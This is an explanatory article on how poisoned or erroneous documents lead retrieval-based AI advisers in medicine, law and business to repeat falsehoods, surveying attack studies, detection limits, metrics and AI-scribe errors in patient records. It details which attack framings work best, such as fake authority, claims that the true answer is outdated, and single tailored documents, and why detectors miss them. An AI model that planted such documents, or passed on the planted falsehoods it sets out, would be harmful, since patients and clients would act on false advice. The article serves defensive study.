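# Poisoned documents and the advice of AI models in medicine, law and business

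## What a poisoned document is and how it reaches an answer

AI models that give advice in medicine, law and business often work from documents supplied by other software, such as a patient's chart, a page of search results, a court filing or a company policy. A document is poisoned if it contains a falsehood that can change the model's answer. An attacker or someone testing the system may have planted the falsehood, or it may be an honest mistake.

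Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York made simple poisoned documents by adding a single fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. They then gave these to several language models (AI systems that read and write text). One altered note told patients with bleeding from esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Nobody had tampered with the models; the only change was a false sentence in a kind of document that is usually accurate.

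### From the corpus to the person who acts

Many advisory systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the outside sources to the delivered response. Suppose the cold-milk note lies in a hospital's archive, and a nurse asks the hospital's AI assistant what a patient recovering from esophageal bleeding may drink at home.

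The archive is the corpus, the collection from which the system fetches. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The software doesn't check whether a passage is true at this step, so it processes the cold-milk sentence like any other.

When the question arrives, the retriever (the component that picks which documents the model sees) turns it into numbers as well and takes the closest passages. Closeness shows that a passage is about the question, as the cold-milk passage is. False text can therefore make up a much larger share of what the model sees than of the corpus. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added three false entries per question to stores of roughly 250 entries each. These made up about 1.2% of the stored material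 but 20% of what the retriever returned (three of the fifteen entries).

Software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers: the instructions, the question, the documents and any results from other programs. By now the discharge note may be a few lines among many, without the letterhead or date that a human reader would use to judge it. The model's answer may repeat the milk advice, leave it out or contradict it. The nurse reads a fluent paragraph and is the last person who can catch an error before she tells the patient. If she files the answer in the chart, any falsehood in it goes back into the corpus under her name.

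Some documents reach the model without passing through a retriever. An application can load a chart directly by patient number, so a false entry in it enters the context without having to outrank other documents. Tool output, the text that comes back when a model calls other software, also goes directly into the context. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, uses its output to choose and call functions, and puts the results into the next prompt. If a guideline lookup returns an outdated dose, that dose goes into the next prompt, and someone who inspects only the corpus will miss it.

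### Four failures that people confuse

The word "poisoning" covers several failures that need different repairs, and people also use it for some that involve no poisoned document at all. Bad advice about milk could come out of the hospital's assistant in any of these ways:

- A false statement in a document: the discharge note recommends cold milk, and the model passes the recommendation on.
- An instruction hidden in a document, or prompt injection: a line in the note addresses the model and orders it to recommend milk.
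- Corrupted training data, or training-data poisoning: someone seeds the web with articles praising milk for bleeding, a developer trains a model on them, and the model recommends milk with no note in front of it.
- A falsehood the model invents, or hallucination: neither the training data nor the note recommends milk, and the model does so anyway.

Official vocabularies don't distinguish these kinds of attack very well. NIST lists the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although a passage that only states something false contains no instruction. Xu and colleagues do separate corpus poisoning from instructions that arrive through retrieved text, but they sort attacks by where the attacker first acts, so a planted command and a planted false fact can both fall into their poisoning category. OWASP (2026), which publishes security guidance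 for software developers, ranks the ten main risks for language-model applications. According to the security news site SC World, the list has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, misinformation, and weaknesses in the embedding layer that let attackers poison retrieval results. A forged discharge note could plausibly go under three of those four entries.

The labels matter when someone chooses a defense. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with the retrieved text and flag attacks. The training data included a category called "poisoning". The detector caught 99.4% of malicious texts in test material from the same generator as the training data. But it flagged only two of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark of fluent passages that state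 false answers and contain no instructions. The same model had caught 14.3% before this training, so learning to spot instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai treats the result as a limit of scope and advises a separate check on facts.

Karunanidhi reports a similar split. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of 360 false entries. One of those entries gave the wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account, and nothing in such a sentence shows that it is false. Karunanidhi concludes that telling false from true generally requires information from outside the text.

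That conclusion is strongest for facts about a particular person or firm. A checker with medical references may reject a general claim, such as advice to give cold milk for a bleeding esophagus, but it cannot catch a wrong blood type in a chart unless it can see the laboratory result. The wording of a false passage does little to reveal either kind of error. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a screen for unnatural language did worse than random guessing at separating machine-written false passages from clean text.

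Training-data poisoning differs mainly in that the model itself learns the falsehood. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes a study in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Deleting a false note from the corpus a model searches keeps it out of the next answer, but once the model has learned a falsehood, the developer has to retrain the model or correct it some other way.

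A wrong answer doesn't reveal which of these failures produced it. As *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) points out, models reproduce common falsehoods with no attack at all. For *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), a study of how to trace bad answers to their sources, researchers collected 100 wrong answers from each dataset that had arisen without any poisoned text. A sensible first check is to see whether the falsehood appears anywhere in the context, then take that document out and ask again several times. If the milk advice disappears, the document is the likely cause. If it persists, the fault probably lies in the model, or in a second document that nobody has found yet. (Some studies muddy this further by using "hallucination" for the repetition of a planted falsehood.)

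### Planted and accidental falsehoods

Testers planted the false cold-milk sentence, but many false statements get into documents by accident. A clerk types 50 mg instead of 5 mg, a scanner loses a decimal point, or an old guideline stays in the folder after its replacement comes out. A planted error can look exactly like an accidental one.

Many defenses, however, are designed to detect an attacker, not to check whether a document's claims are true. A rule that admits only documents from the hospital's own staff would keep out a stranger's forged guideline but let the clerk's 50 mg through under the hospital's name. The trust labels in Karunanidhi's system have this limitation by design. They record the channel through which a text arrived, so they don't show whether the text is accurate.

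A defense can also catch accidental errors but miss deliberate ones. If a system compares several documents and follows the majority, it will reject a typing error that appears in only one of them. Staff do sometimes copy an error from note to note, and an attacker can write as many false documents as needed. Karunanidhi used three false entries per question, and the PoisonedRAG attack uses five passages. Xu and colleagues note that defenses which pool several passages often assume that the malicious ones are a limited minority. A range check on doses has the same weakness. It catches the clerk's tenfold error, but an attacker who knows the range can pick a harmful dose inside it.

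Checking a claim against an independent reference works no matter who wrote the claim, at least when such a reference exists and is correct.

The security literature focuses mostly on attackers, partly because of how studies are selected. Xu and colleagues, for example, searched for works with a security term in the title or abstract and excluded evaluations of ordinary RAG quality. *RAGStress* (2026) instead tests systems whose knowledge base has degraded. A defense that performs well against attackers still needs a separate test on everyday errors before a hospital or law firm relies on it for both.

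### The basic measures

Three measures recur throughout the research, under a confusing range of names.

| Measure | How to compute it | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Tests in which the answer repeats, elaborates or acts on the falsehood, divided by all tests | attack success rate (ASR), susceptibility, hallucination rate |
| Clean accuracy | Correct answers divided by all questions, with no poisoned document present | benign accuracy, clean utility |
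| False alarm rate | True documents or statements that a defense rejects, divided by all true ones it examines | false positive rate (FPR), over-defense |

An answer that mentions the milk advice in order to warn against it doesn't count as adoption. A scoring program that only searches for the word "milk" will wrongly count it.

The names of these measures are unreliable, so a reader should check the definition each time. Rai reports an attack success rate of 0.6%, but this is the share of attacks that the detector failed to flag. No model answered a question, so the number doesn't measure how often a false answer would have reached a user.

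The adoption rate also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one false document in the corpus. The retriever brings that document into the context for 80 of them, and the model repeats the falsehood in 40. The adoption rate can legitimately be reported as 40% of all questions or 50% of those where the false document reached the context. *RAG Safety* (2025), which deals with systems that retrieve from a network of linked facts, uses an "Attack Generated Ratio" that counts only questions whose false answer the system had retrieved. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested 50 questions on a clean corpus and the same 50 on a corpus with 30% poisoned documents. Its scoring counts a miss for the detector even when the poisoned document never entered the context and so could not have been detected.

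A low adoption rate doesn't mean the system is still useful, because a system that refuses every question has an adoption rate of zero. Karunanidhi objects to attack success rate for this reason and reports how much of the system's usefulness survives. Accuracy fell from 85% on the clean store to 30% with the false entries present, so the system kept about 35% of its usefulness. Only part of that loss came from the model adopting the false answer.

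Even a low false alarm rate can affect many documents. Rai's detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts, and at that rate a firm with 100,000 sound documents would see 2,600 of them set aside. Rai also tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a public detector from Meta, which caught 90% of the attacks but flagged 69% of the harmless material. A vendor could truthfully quote the 90% alone, but with that many false alarms the detector is close to useless. Karunanidhi's screening system refused 109 of 124,462 genuine conversation entries, because they contained strings that looked like passwords, and none of the 360 false ones.

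Figures from different studies can rarely be ranked against each other, even when their definitions match. Xu and colleagues cite a 97% success rate for PoisonedRAG, which applies to an attacker who knows the question in advance and can insert five passages tailored to it. An attacker with less knowledge or less access might do far worse against the same system.

### The order of the work

The first step in protecting an advisory system is to find its entry points, which are all the routes by which text gets into the context, including charts the application loads directly and tools the model calls. The second is to plant test falsehoods at those points, in a copy of the system that no patient or client depends on, and record the adoption rate and the clean accuracy. The third is to add defenses, run the same tests again and count false alarms. Without the figures from the second step, nobody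 can tell whether adoption fell because the system handles falsehoods better or because it answers fewer questions.

The last job is to remove the poisoned documents that the tests and users find. There is less research on this than one might expect. Xu and colleagues collected 64 attack studies and 56 defense studies. In 42 of the attack studies, the attack begins in the corpus, but only four of the defense studies work mainly on protecting or repairing it. Deleting the cold-milk note takes a moment, but finding the summaries and letters that already repeat its advice is much harder.

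## Why a model repeats a false document

A false document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it for the user's question and the model then repeats the false claim instead of giving another answer. The cold-milk note does no harm if the retriever ranks it too low to reach the context, or if the model still gives the correct advice after reading it.

To succeed, a poisoned document must be retrieved and must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and tested documents that met one or both. Documents that only restated the question were always retrieved, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 2–6% of questions. Text tuned only to steer the model was never retrieved, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 1–2% of questions. With documents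 that met both conditions, it did so for 90–99% of questions.

The adoption rate is therefore a product:

P(adopted) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The last term covers only cases where the false document reached the context. If the retriever adds it to the context for 90% of questions, and the model repeats the falsehood in 40% of those cases, the adoption rate is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Halving either factor lowers the rate to 0.18, and halving both lowers it to 0.09.

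The risk that a model repeats a false document is the chance that the document reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then repeats it. Cutting either factor by the same proportion lowers the risk equally, but both defenses have drawbacks. A stricter retriever may also drop true documents, and a model that resists false documents may also resist a genuine correction. Where an application loads a chart directly, the first factor is 1, so the risk depends entirely on the second.

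The formula leaves out falsehoods that the model would have repeated without any document, so a tester should first ask each question with a clean corpus and exclude any question whose answer already contains the falsehood.

### From five false documents to one

Zou and colleagues planted five false documents for every question, and the retriever returned five passages, so the model usually saw little else. The model gave the attacker's answer to 88–99% of questions, even though the attacker couldn't inspect the retriever. Results were about the same in a test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, so a huge corpus gave little protection. But the experiment is less informative about how a model handles disagreement, because nearly all the passages agreed.

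An outsider who can edit one web page may not be able to plant five documents, so later researchers tested attacks that need only one. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack in which the document covers every part of the question and cites an authority for the false answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented the falsehood as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks, including AuthChain and one of its own, on cheap and stronger models.

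| Study | False documents per question | Corpus | Models | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | 1 | The same three collections | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Samples of about 115 to 9,139 passages | Four small models | 61–91% |
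| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | The same three benchmarks | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43–65% (average for each attack) |

All four studies took their questions from the same public benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. On the four cheaper models that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, average attack success rates ran from 55% to 84%, so stronger models help, but a newer version isn't always safer. Their own attack, which involves stating the true answer and arguing against it, succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5.

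*One Shot Dominance* reports retrieval separately, so a reader can calculate how often the models accepted a false document once it was retrieved. On HotpotQA, the retriever found the false document for 98% of questions and the average adoption rate was 87.0%, so the models accepted it in about 89% of the cases where they saw it. On MS-MARCO, the figures were 91% and 81.5%, which gives about 90%. The models were about equally easy to mislead on both datasets, and the overall rate was lower on MS-MARCO because the retriever found the false document less often. Someone who saw only the overall rates might have concluded that the models were harder to mislead on MS-MARCO.

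A false document doesn't need a high rank to change a model's answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, Lu and colleagues found that plain false assertions ranked first for 90% of questions but changed only 30–46% of answers. Their own documents, framed as corrections, ranked first for only 47% of questions but changed 86–91% of answers. The ranking figures are rough because they count any planted document, not just the one written for the question. Once a document is in the context, its content seems to matter more than its rank.

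### What the model learned in training

A model learns answers to many questions in training, and a document may contradict them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between two documents and from inconsistencies within the training.

Early experiments on such conflicts gave seemingly contradictory results. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, they followed the contradicting document about 96% of the time. The results probably differ because of how the researchers made the false documents. The earlier team swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage describing the original person, while the later team used fluent, coherent passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise attributes the models' early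 resistance to crude substitutions.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books. Each question came right after a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so some of this is unsurprising. But even on the one-third of questions about the best-known subjects, both models followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

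Claude and GPT-5.5 repeated the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question. In a second version of the test, which placed the model's own earlier answer in the conversation before the false sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85% and GPT-5.5's to 84%. Their rates fell to about 71% for the best-known subjects but stayed near 95% for obscure ones. Gemini's rate hardly changed. So knowing a fact offers some protection, but mainly when something has prompted the model to recall it before it reads the document.

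A subject's fame may not be the best predictor of whether a model resists a false document about it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or attract dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a stand-in for such instability and found no effect, but that study tested film credits, which rarely change. It's hard to say which pattern drug doses or legal rules would follow.

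The relevant questions for an advisory system are obscure ones, such as which drugs a particular patient is allergic to or what notice period a private contract requires. No model learned these facts in training, so if the document gets one wrong, the model has no competing answer, and a stronger model has no advantage over a weaker one.

### Agreement, authority and claims of an update

Other documents in the context can supply a correct answer that competes with the false one. *One Shot Dominance* took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided, altered the correct answer in genuine documents, and mixed the altered documents with true ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time when half the documents were true and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were true.

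Retrieving more passages doesn't always stop a model from repeating a false one, because the extra passages may not contradict it. Zhurekbay and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to twenty, with only one of them false, and two small models still adopted the false answer 83–93% of the time. This was probably because the extra passages were about the right topic but didn't all state the answer. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, of which about five were false, and the rate on HotpotQA fell to 41–43%, which is still high given that only about a tenth of the passages were false.

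The effect of passage order is uncertain. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which larger models favored evidence that came later, and models in general preferred evidence that matched what they had learned. Zhurekbay and colleagues put the false passage in each of the five positions in the context, and the rate changed by no more than four points.

Signs of authority can undo much of the protection that true documents give. When *One Shot Dominance* added institutional backing and recent dates to the altered documents, the average rate across three GPT models rose from 32.2% to 60.9% with half the documents true. With three quarters true, it was still about 45%. The institutions had endorsed nothing, and their supposed backing was just text added to the altered documents. Hospital notes carry their own clinical authority, which is discussed below with the evidence on patient records.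 More names don't seem to add much after the first few, since the results changed little when Lu and colleagues varied the number of invented authorities from five to twenty-five.

True documents benefit from good writing too. The same study rewrote true documents so that each one contained the whole chain of facts a question needed. With three false documents for every true one, average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.2%. An organization may gain some protection by keeping its reference documents complete and self-contained, without having to detect false ones.

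Invented authority works less well on stronger models, but a claim that older knowledge is out of date keeps most of its force. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack that uses one false document per question, and one version of it presents the true answer as outdated. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared this version with AuthChain:

| Framing of the false document | Four cheaper models | Four stronger models | GPT-5.5 |
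|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority (AuthChain) | 73.9% | 49.3% | 29–47% |
| Older answer is outdated | 76.5% | 64.7% | 69–91% |

A model can detect that a document contradicts a fact it learned in training, but it can't determine from training alone whether the fact has since changed. Supplying such changes is one of the main reasons to use RAG. A genuine notice that a dose limit has fallen contradicts the model's training just as a false one would, so a model trained to distrust every such claim would keep giving the old dose.

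Models are also more likely to repeat a false document that explicitly rebuts the true answer. In the same study, documents that named the true answer and explained it away succeeded about 75% of the time on four models, against 58% for documents that only asserted the false one. But their success rate fell from 83.5% to 53.2% on stronger models, the largest drop of any framing. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that naming the true answer gives a strong model something definite to check.

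### The instruction to answer only from the documents

Developers often tell a model to answer only from the documents supplied, since this discourages it from inventing facts. A model that follows this instruction also ignores knowledge that might have contradicted a false document. Zou and colleagues used such an instruction in their main experiments.

Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of a model's instructions using 100 questions, each with one false sentence presented as a document. All five models gave the false answer 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. No other change in the study had nearly as large an effect.

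These low figures show that the 98–99% rates for a lone false sentence partly reflect a default that developers can change, at least in models that follow instructions well. They don't mean that a hospital should tell its assistant to rely on its own knowledge, which doesn't include facts from the chart such as a patient's last potassium reading. Every document in the test was false, so the experiment couldn't show how many true documents the models would have ignored under the same instruction.

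### How much a document should count

Deferring to documents is often the right thing to do, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for when it isn't. Suppose an assistant finds a web page saying that a regulator has withdrawn a common drug. Before anyone read the page, the chance of a withdrawal was 1%. The site reports a withdrawal 95% of the time when one has happened and 2% of the time when it hasn't.

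Out of 10,000 such cases, the drug really has been withdrawn in 100, and the site says so in 95 of them. In the other 9,900 the site wrongly reports a withdrawal 198 times. A reader who sees the report is in one of 293 cases, of which 95 are true:

P(true | reported) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

The page should raise belief that the drug is off the market from 1% to about 32%. That increase is a good reason to check with the regulator, but it doesn't justify presenting the claim to a patient as fact.

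Suppose an attacker wrote the page and would have claimed a withdrawal whether or not one had happened. The page is then equally likely in both cases, so belief in the withdrawal stays at 1%. A reader usually can't tell whether an attacker wrote the page. If there is a 10% chance that it is such a forgery, belief should rise only to about 8%.

The same arithmetic shows why general suspicion is a poor policy. If the notice comes from the regulator's own site, and the regulator wrongly announces a withdrawal once in 10,000 cases, the model should be about 99% confident that the withdrawal is real. The wording may be identical on both sites, but the regulator is less likely to announce a withdrawal that hasn't happened.

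A matching, independent report from a second site with the same error rates would raise belief from 32% to about 96%. If the second site copied the first, belief should stay at 32%. Five documents planted by one author are no more evidence than one, yet a model that follows the majority of its context counts them as five independent sources. Confident prose and the name of an institution are also weak evidence, because a forger can easily add them.

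### Do the laboratory rates hold in practice?

The highest rates probably overstate the danger. The attacker in these experiments usually knows the exact question in advance and writes a document to match it. The questions have short factual answers, such as a name or a number. Usually nobody else is trying to influence the answer.

A poisoning attack succeeds much less often when other attackers push different false answers to the same question. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measured this effect. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 73.8% alone to 7.6% under competition. When the attacker could inspect the retriever, it fell from 84.2% to 12.3%. The strongest method tested fell from 87% to 58%. Chen and colleagues conclude that single-attacker rates are an upper bound on what one attacker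 can achieve.

These figures are less reassuring for the person asking the question, because they count how often a particular attacker succeeds. When one attacker fails, the user may get another attacker's falsehood instead. Attackers are also most likely to compete over contested public questions, such as elections or product comparisons, and are unlikely to compete over a line in one patient's chart.

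More realistic use also lowers the rates, but they remain too high for a hospital to accept. On GPT-3.5, three rounds of related conversation before the question lowered AuthChain's success rate from 74–90% to 54–61%. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that could search the corpus repeatedly, and it gave the false answer to 52–72% of questions.

An attacker needs to guess the topic of a question, but not its exact wording. In *One Shot Dominance*, rewording the questions after planting the documents lowered no attack's success rate by more than six points. Chen and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each question, built the attacks with five and tested them on the other five. Without competitors, PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time, about the same as with the exact wording. The questions people ask a medical or legal assistant are often predictable, which makes their topics easier to guess.

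*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 planted texts to affect up to 2,000 varied questions, with success rates above 90%. The attacker could inspect the retriever and aimed to make the model refuse to answer or pass on a malicious link. A false fact has to fit its question more closely, so the result is better evidence that planted texts can reach the model's context than that they can change its factual advice. Accidental errors don't require anyone to guess users' questions, since an outdated guideline already covers the topic clinicians ask about.

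A stronger objection is that results from short answers may not apply to advice. *One Shot Dominance* lists open-ended questions as untested, and a falsehood can appear in more ways in a paragraph of advice, such as a recommendation or one option among several. Scoring is also a problem because Zhurekbay and colleagues only searched each response for the false answer, which also counts responses that reject it. Zou and colleagues found similar rates when they checked this kind of scoring by hand, but they used older models that gave brief answers.

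An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to show whether a particular system repeats planted falsehoods. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their planted documents did not target, and the documents changed at most 0.4% of the answers. A planted document can therefore produce a false answer to its target question nearly every time while barely changing the system's overall score.

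## False statements in patient records

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly planted false answers to trivia questions. Patient records contain many false statements that nobody planted, and often only the patient would recognize them as false.

### Who writes in a record

Much of the text in patient records is copied. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied six years of notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. By 2022, residents (doctors in training) typed or dictated only 9% of the text in their daily notes. They copied 56% from elsewhere in the chart, and templates filled in most of the rest. Copying is common outside intensive care too. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) examined more than 104 million notes from the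 Penn Medicine health system. According to the American Medical Association, half the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

Software also writes in patient records. AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the notes, and England's health service uses 27 different ones, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Other tools summarize letters from outside hospitals. A tool at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has helped write discharge letters from patients' records since August 2025, and Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports plans to roll it out nationally. A discharge letter may therefore be one model's summary of notes that another model drafted.

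Patients add their own statements to their records, through messages and consultations. A model that notices a patient's mistaken assumption may still do little to correct it. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction took up 5% of the answer or less, and the rest dealt with the question as asked.

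An interpreter can also change what a patient says before it reaches the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors, and the scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's, probably because they could also use the clinician's original speech.

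### How often the notes are wrong

Notes written by people are the baseline, and they contain errors. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, 4.2% of case notes contained incorrect information, and 11% of patients had at least one wrongly documented plan.

Copied text looks much less accurate. Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer compare the copied parts of 173 residents' notes with medication records, radiology reports, signed orders and other primary data. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. But 61% of the errors were omissions. The other 201 were false or outdated statements, slightly more than one per note. One note still listed dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, as being stopped after doctors had restarted it. These figures come from one reviewer and one intensive care unit, where patients' conditions change quickly, so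 copied text probably goes out of date faster there than in a clinic.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to check 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own visits. The software had invented something in 11.5% of the drafts. In 9.3% it had wrongly included or misattributed something that people really said, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. About 5% of drafts had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, and one of these drafts wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes.

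Physicians can correct a draft before signing it, so these rates don't apply directly to the finished record. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 15% had no edits. Some of those presumably needed none, since the physicians found no fault in about two thirds of the drafts they assessed.

Other studies count errors per sentence, which makes scribes look far more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47%. If such errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30). A buyer comparing two products should check that both vendors counted the same thing.

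A scribe can also make an error without inventing anything. *One note in three* (2026), by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, counts the errors in notes from three commercial scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of the study's test consultations, in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace. The note recorded the splint as applied. Because the clinician had mentioned a splint, a check that only looked for it in the transcript would have passed the note.

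### From a false summary to an appointment letter

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case in London in which an otherwise healthy man in his twenties went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, his general practice used Annie, an AI tool that summarizes incoming documents, to prepare an entry for his record. The entry omitted the tonsillitis and falsely listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses.

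A staff member noticed the mistakes and began correcting them but, according to a health service representative, got distracted and saved the original version. The man later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the entry. The error was discovered the next day, when a nurse asked him about the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

Nolan treats the entry as an AI invention, but the tool may have accurately summarized the wrong document. The entry named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", which looks like placeholder text from a sample document. Either way, the output became an accidental poisoned document for any person or model that later read the record. A human reviewer spotted the problem, but someone then saved the wrong file.

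Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often a doubtful diagnosis passes from one model to another. They had a model rewrite a passage in each of 300 hospital patients' records. In one version, the model also added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarized the hospital stay.

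The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it doesn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Five other models ranged from about 3% to 31%. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. That is milder than the Annie case, but even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary investigation or a change in care.

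Standard quality scores for the summaries didn't detectably change, so a hospital that monitors its summarizer only with these scores would miss the problem. Liu and colleagues tested open-weight models on records that predate AI scribes, so the rates for the strongest current models in a real hospital could be quite different.

### What models accept in a discharge note

The cold-milk note comes from a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Besides the altered discharge summaries, they took false medical claims from health myths on the social media site Reddit and from 300 short patient scenarios that physicians had written and validated.

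Accounts of the study differ on its size. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20, both with more than a million prompts. The journal's summary, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The journal's figures are the ones to use. If each model received the same number of prompts, nine would account for about 1.5 million of the 3.4 million, so the press release may describe an earlier stage of the work.

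The researchers asked each model whether a claim was medically wrong. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they posed each case once in neutral wording and ten more times with a different logical fallacy attached. The rates below come from Science-Based Medicine and from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*. (Reuters has "almost 47%" for discharge notes, from an interview with one of the study's leaders.)

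| Source of the false claims | Wording of the question | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Neutral | 32% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46.1% |
| Reddit | Neutral | 8.9% |
| All three | A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All three | Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |

The gap between 46% and 9% may partly reflect the content of the claims, as well as whether they were written in clinical or chatty prose. The Reddit claims were common myths, which a model has probably seen people debunk many times, while the discharge notes contained new fabrications, some as mild as a glass of milk. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, says that the way a claim is written matters more than whether it's correct. To separate style from content, a tester would have to put the same claim into both kinds of text.

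The slanted questions are a cleaner comparison, because only the framing changed and the claim stayed the same. Most fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. Telling a model that many people supported it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. An appeal to a senior clinician raised acceptance, but only from 32% to 35%. That effect is much smaller than the one in *One Shot Dominance*, where signs of authority nearly doubled the adoption rate when half the documents were true. The two experiments differ in many ways. For example, Omar's team put the endorsement in the question, not in a document. A discharge note also already has a doctor's authority, so an endorsement may add less.

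The share of false claims accepted varied far more between models than between wordings. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, and Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, accepted about 64%. Larger models generally accepted fewer, though Science-Based Medicine notes that the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B had the lowest practical rate.

Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, a pattern the journal's summary describes as consistent. One apparent exception was a medical model called MediPhi, which accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt points out that this was because it refused to answer nearly everything. The models also differed in size and safety training, so the result doesn't prove that medical training makes a model more likely to accept false claims. Still, a hospital shouldn't take the word "medical" in a product's name as evidence of protection against them.

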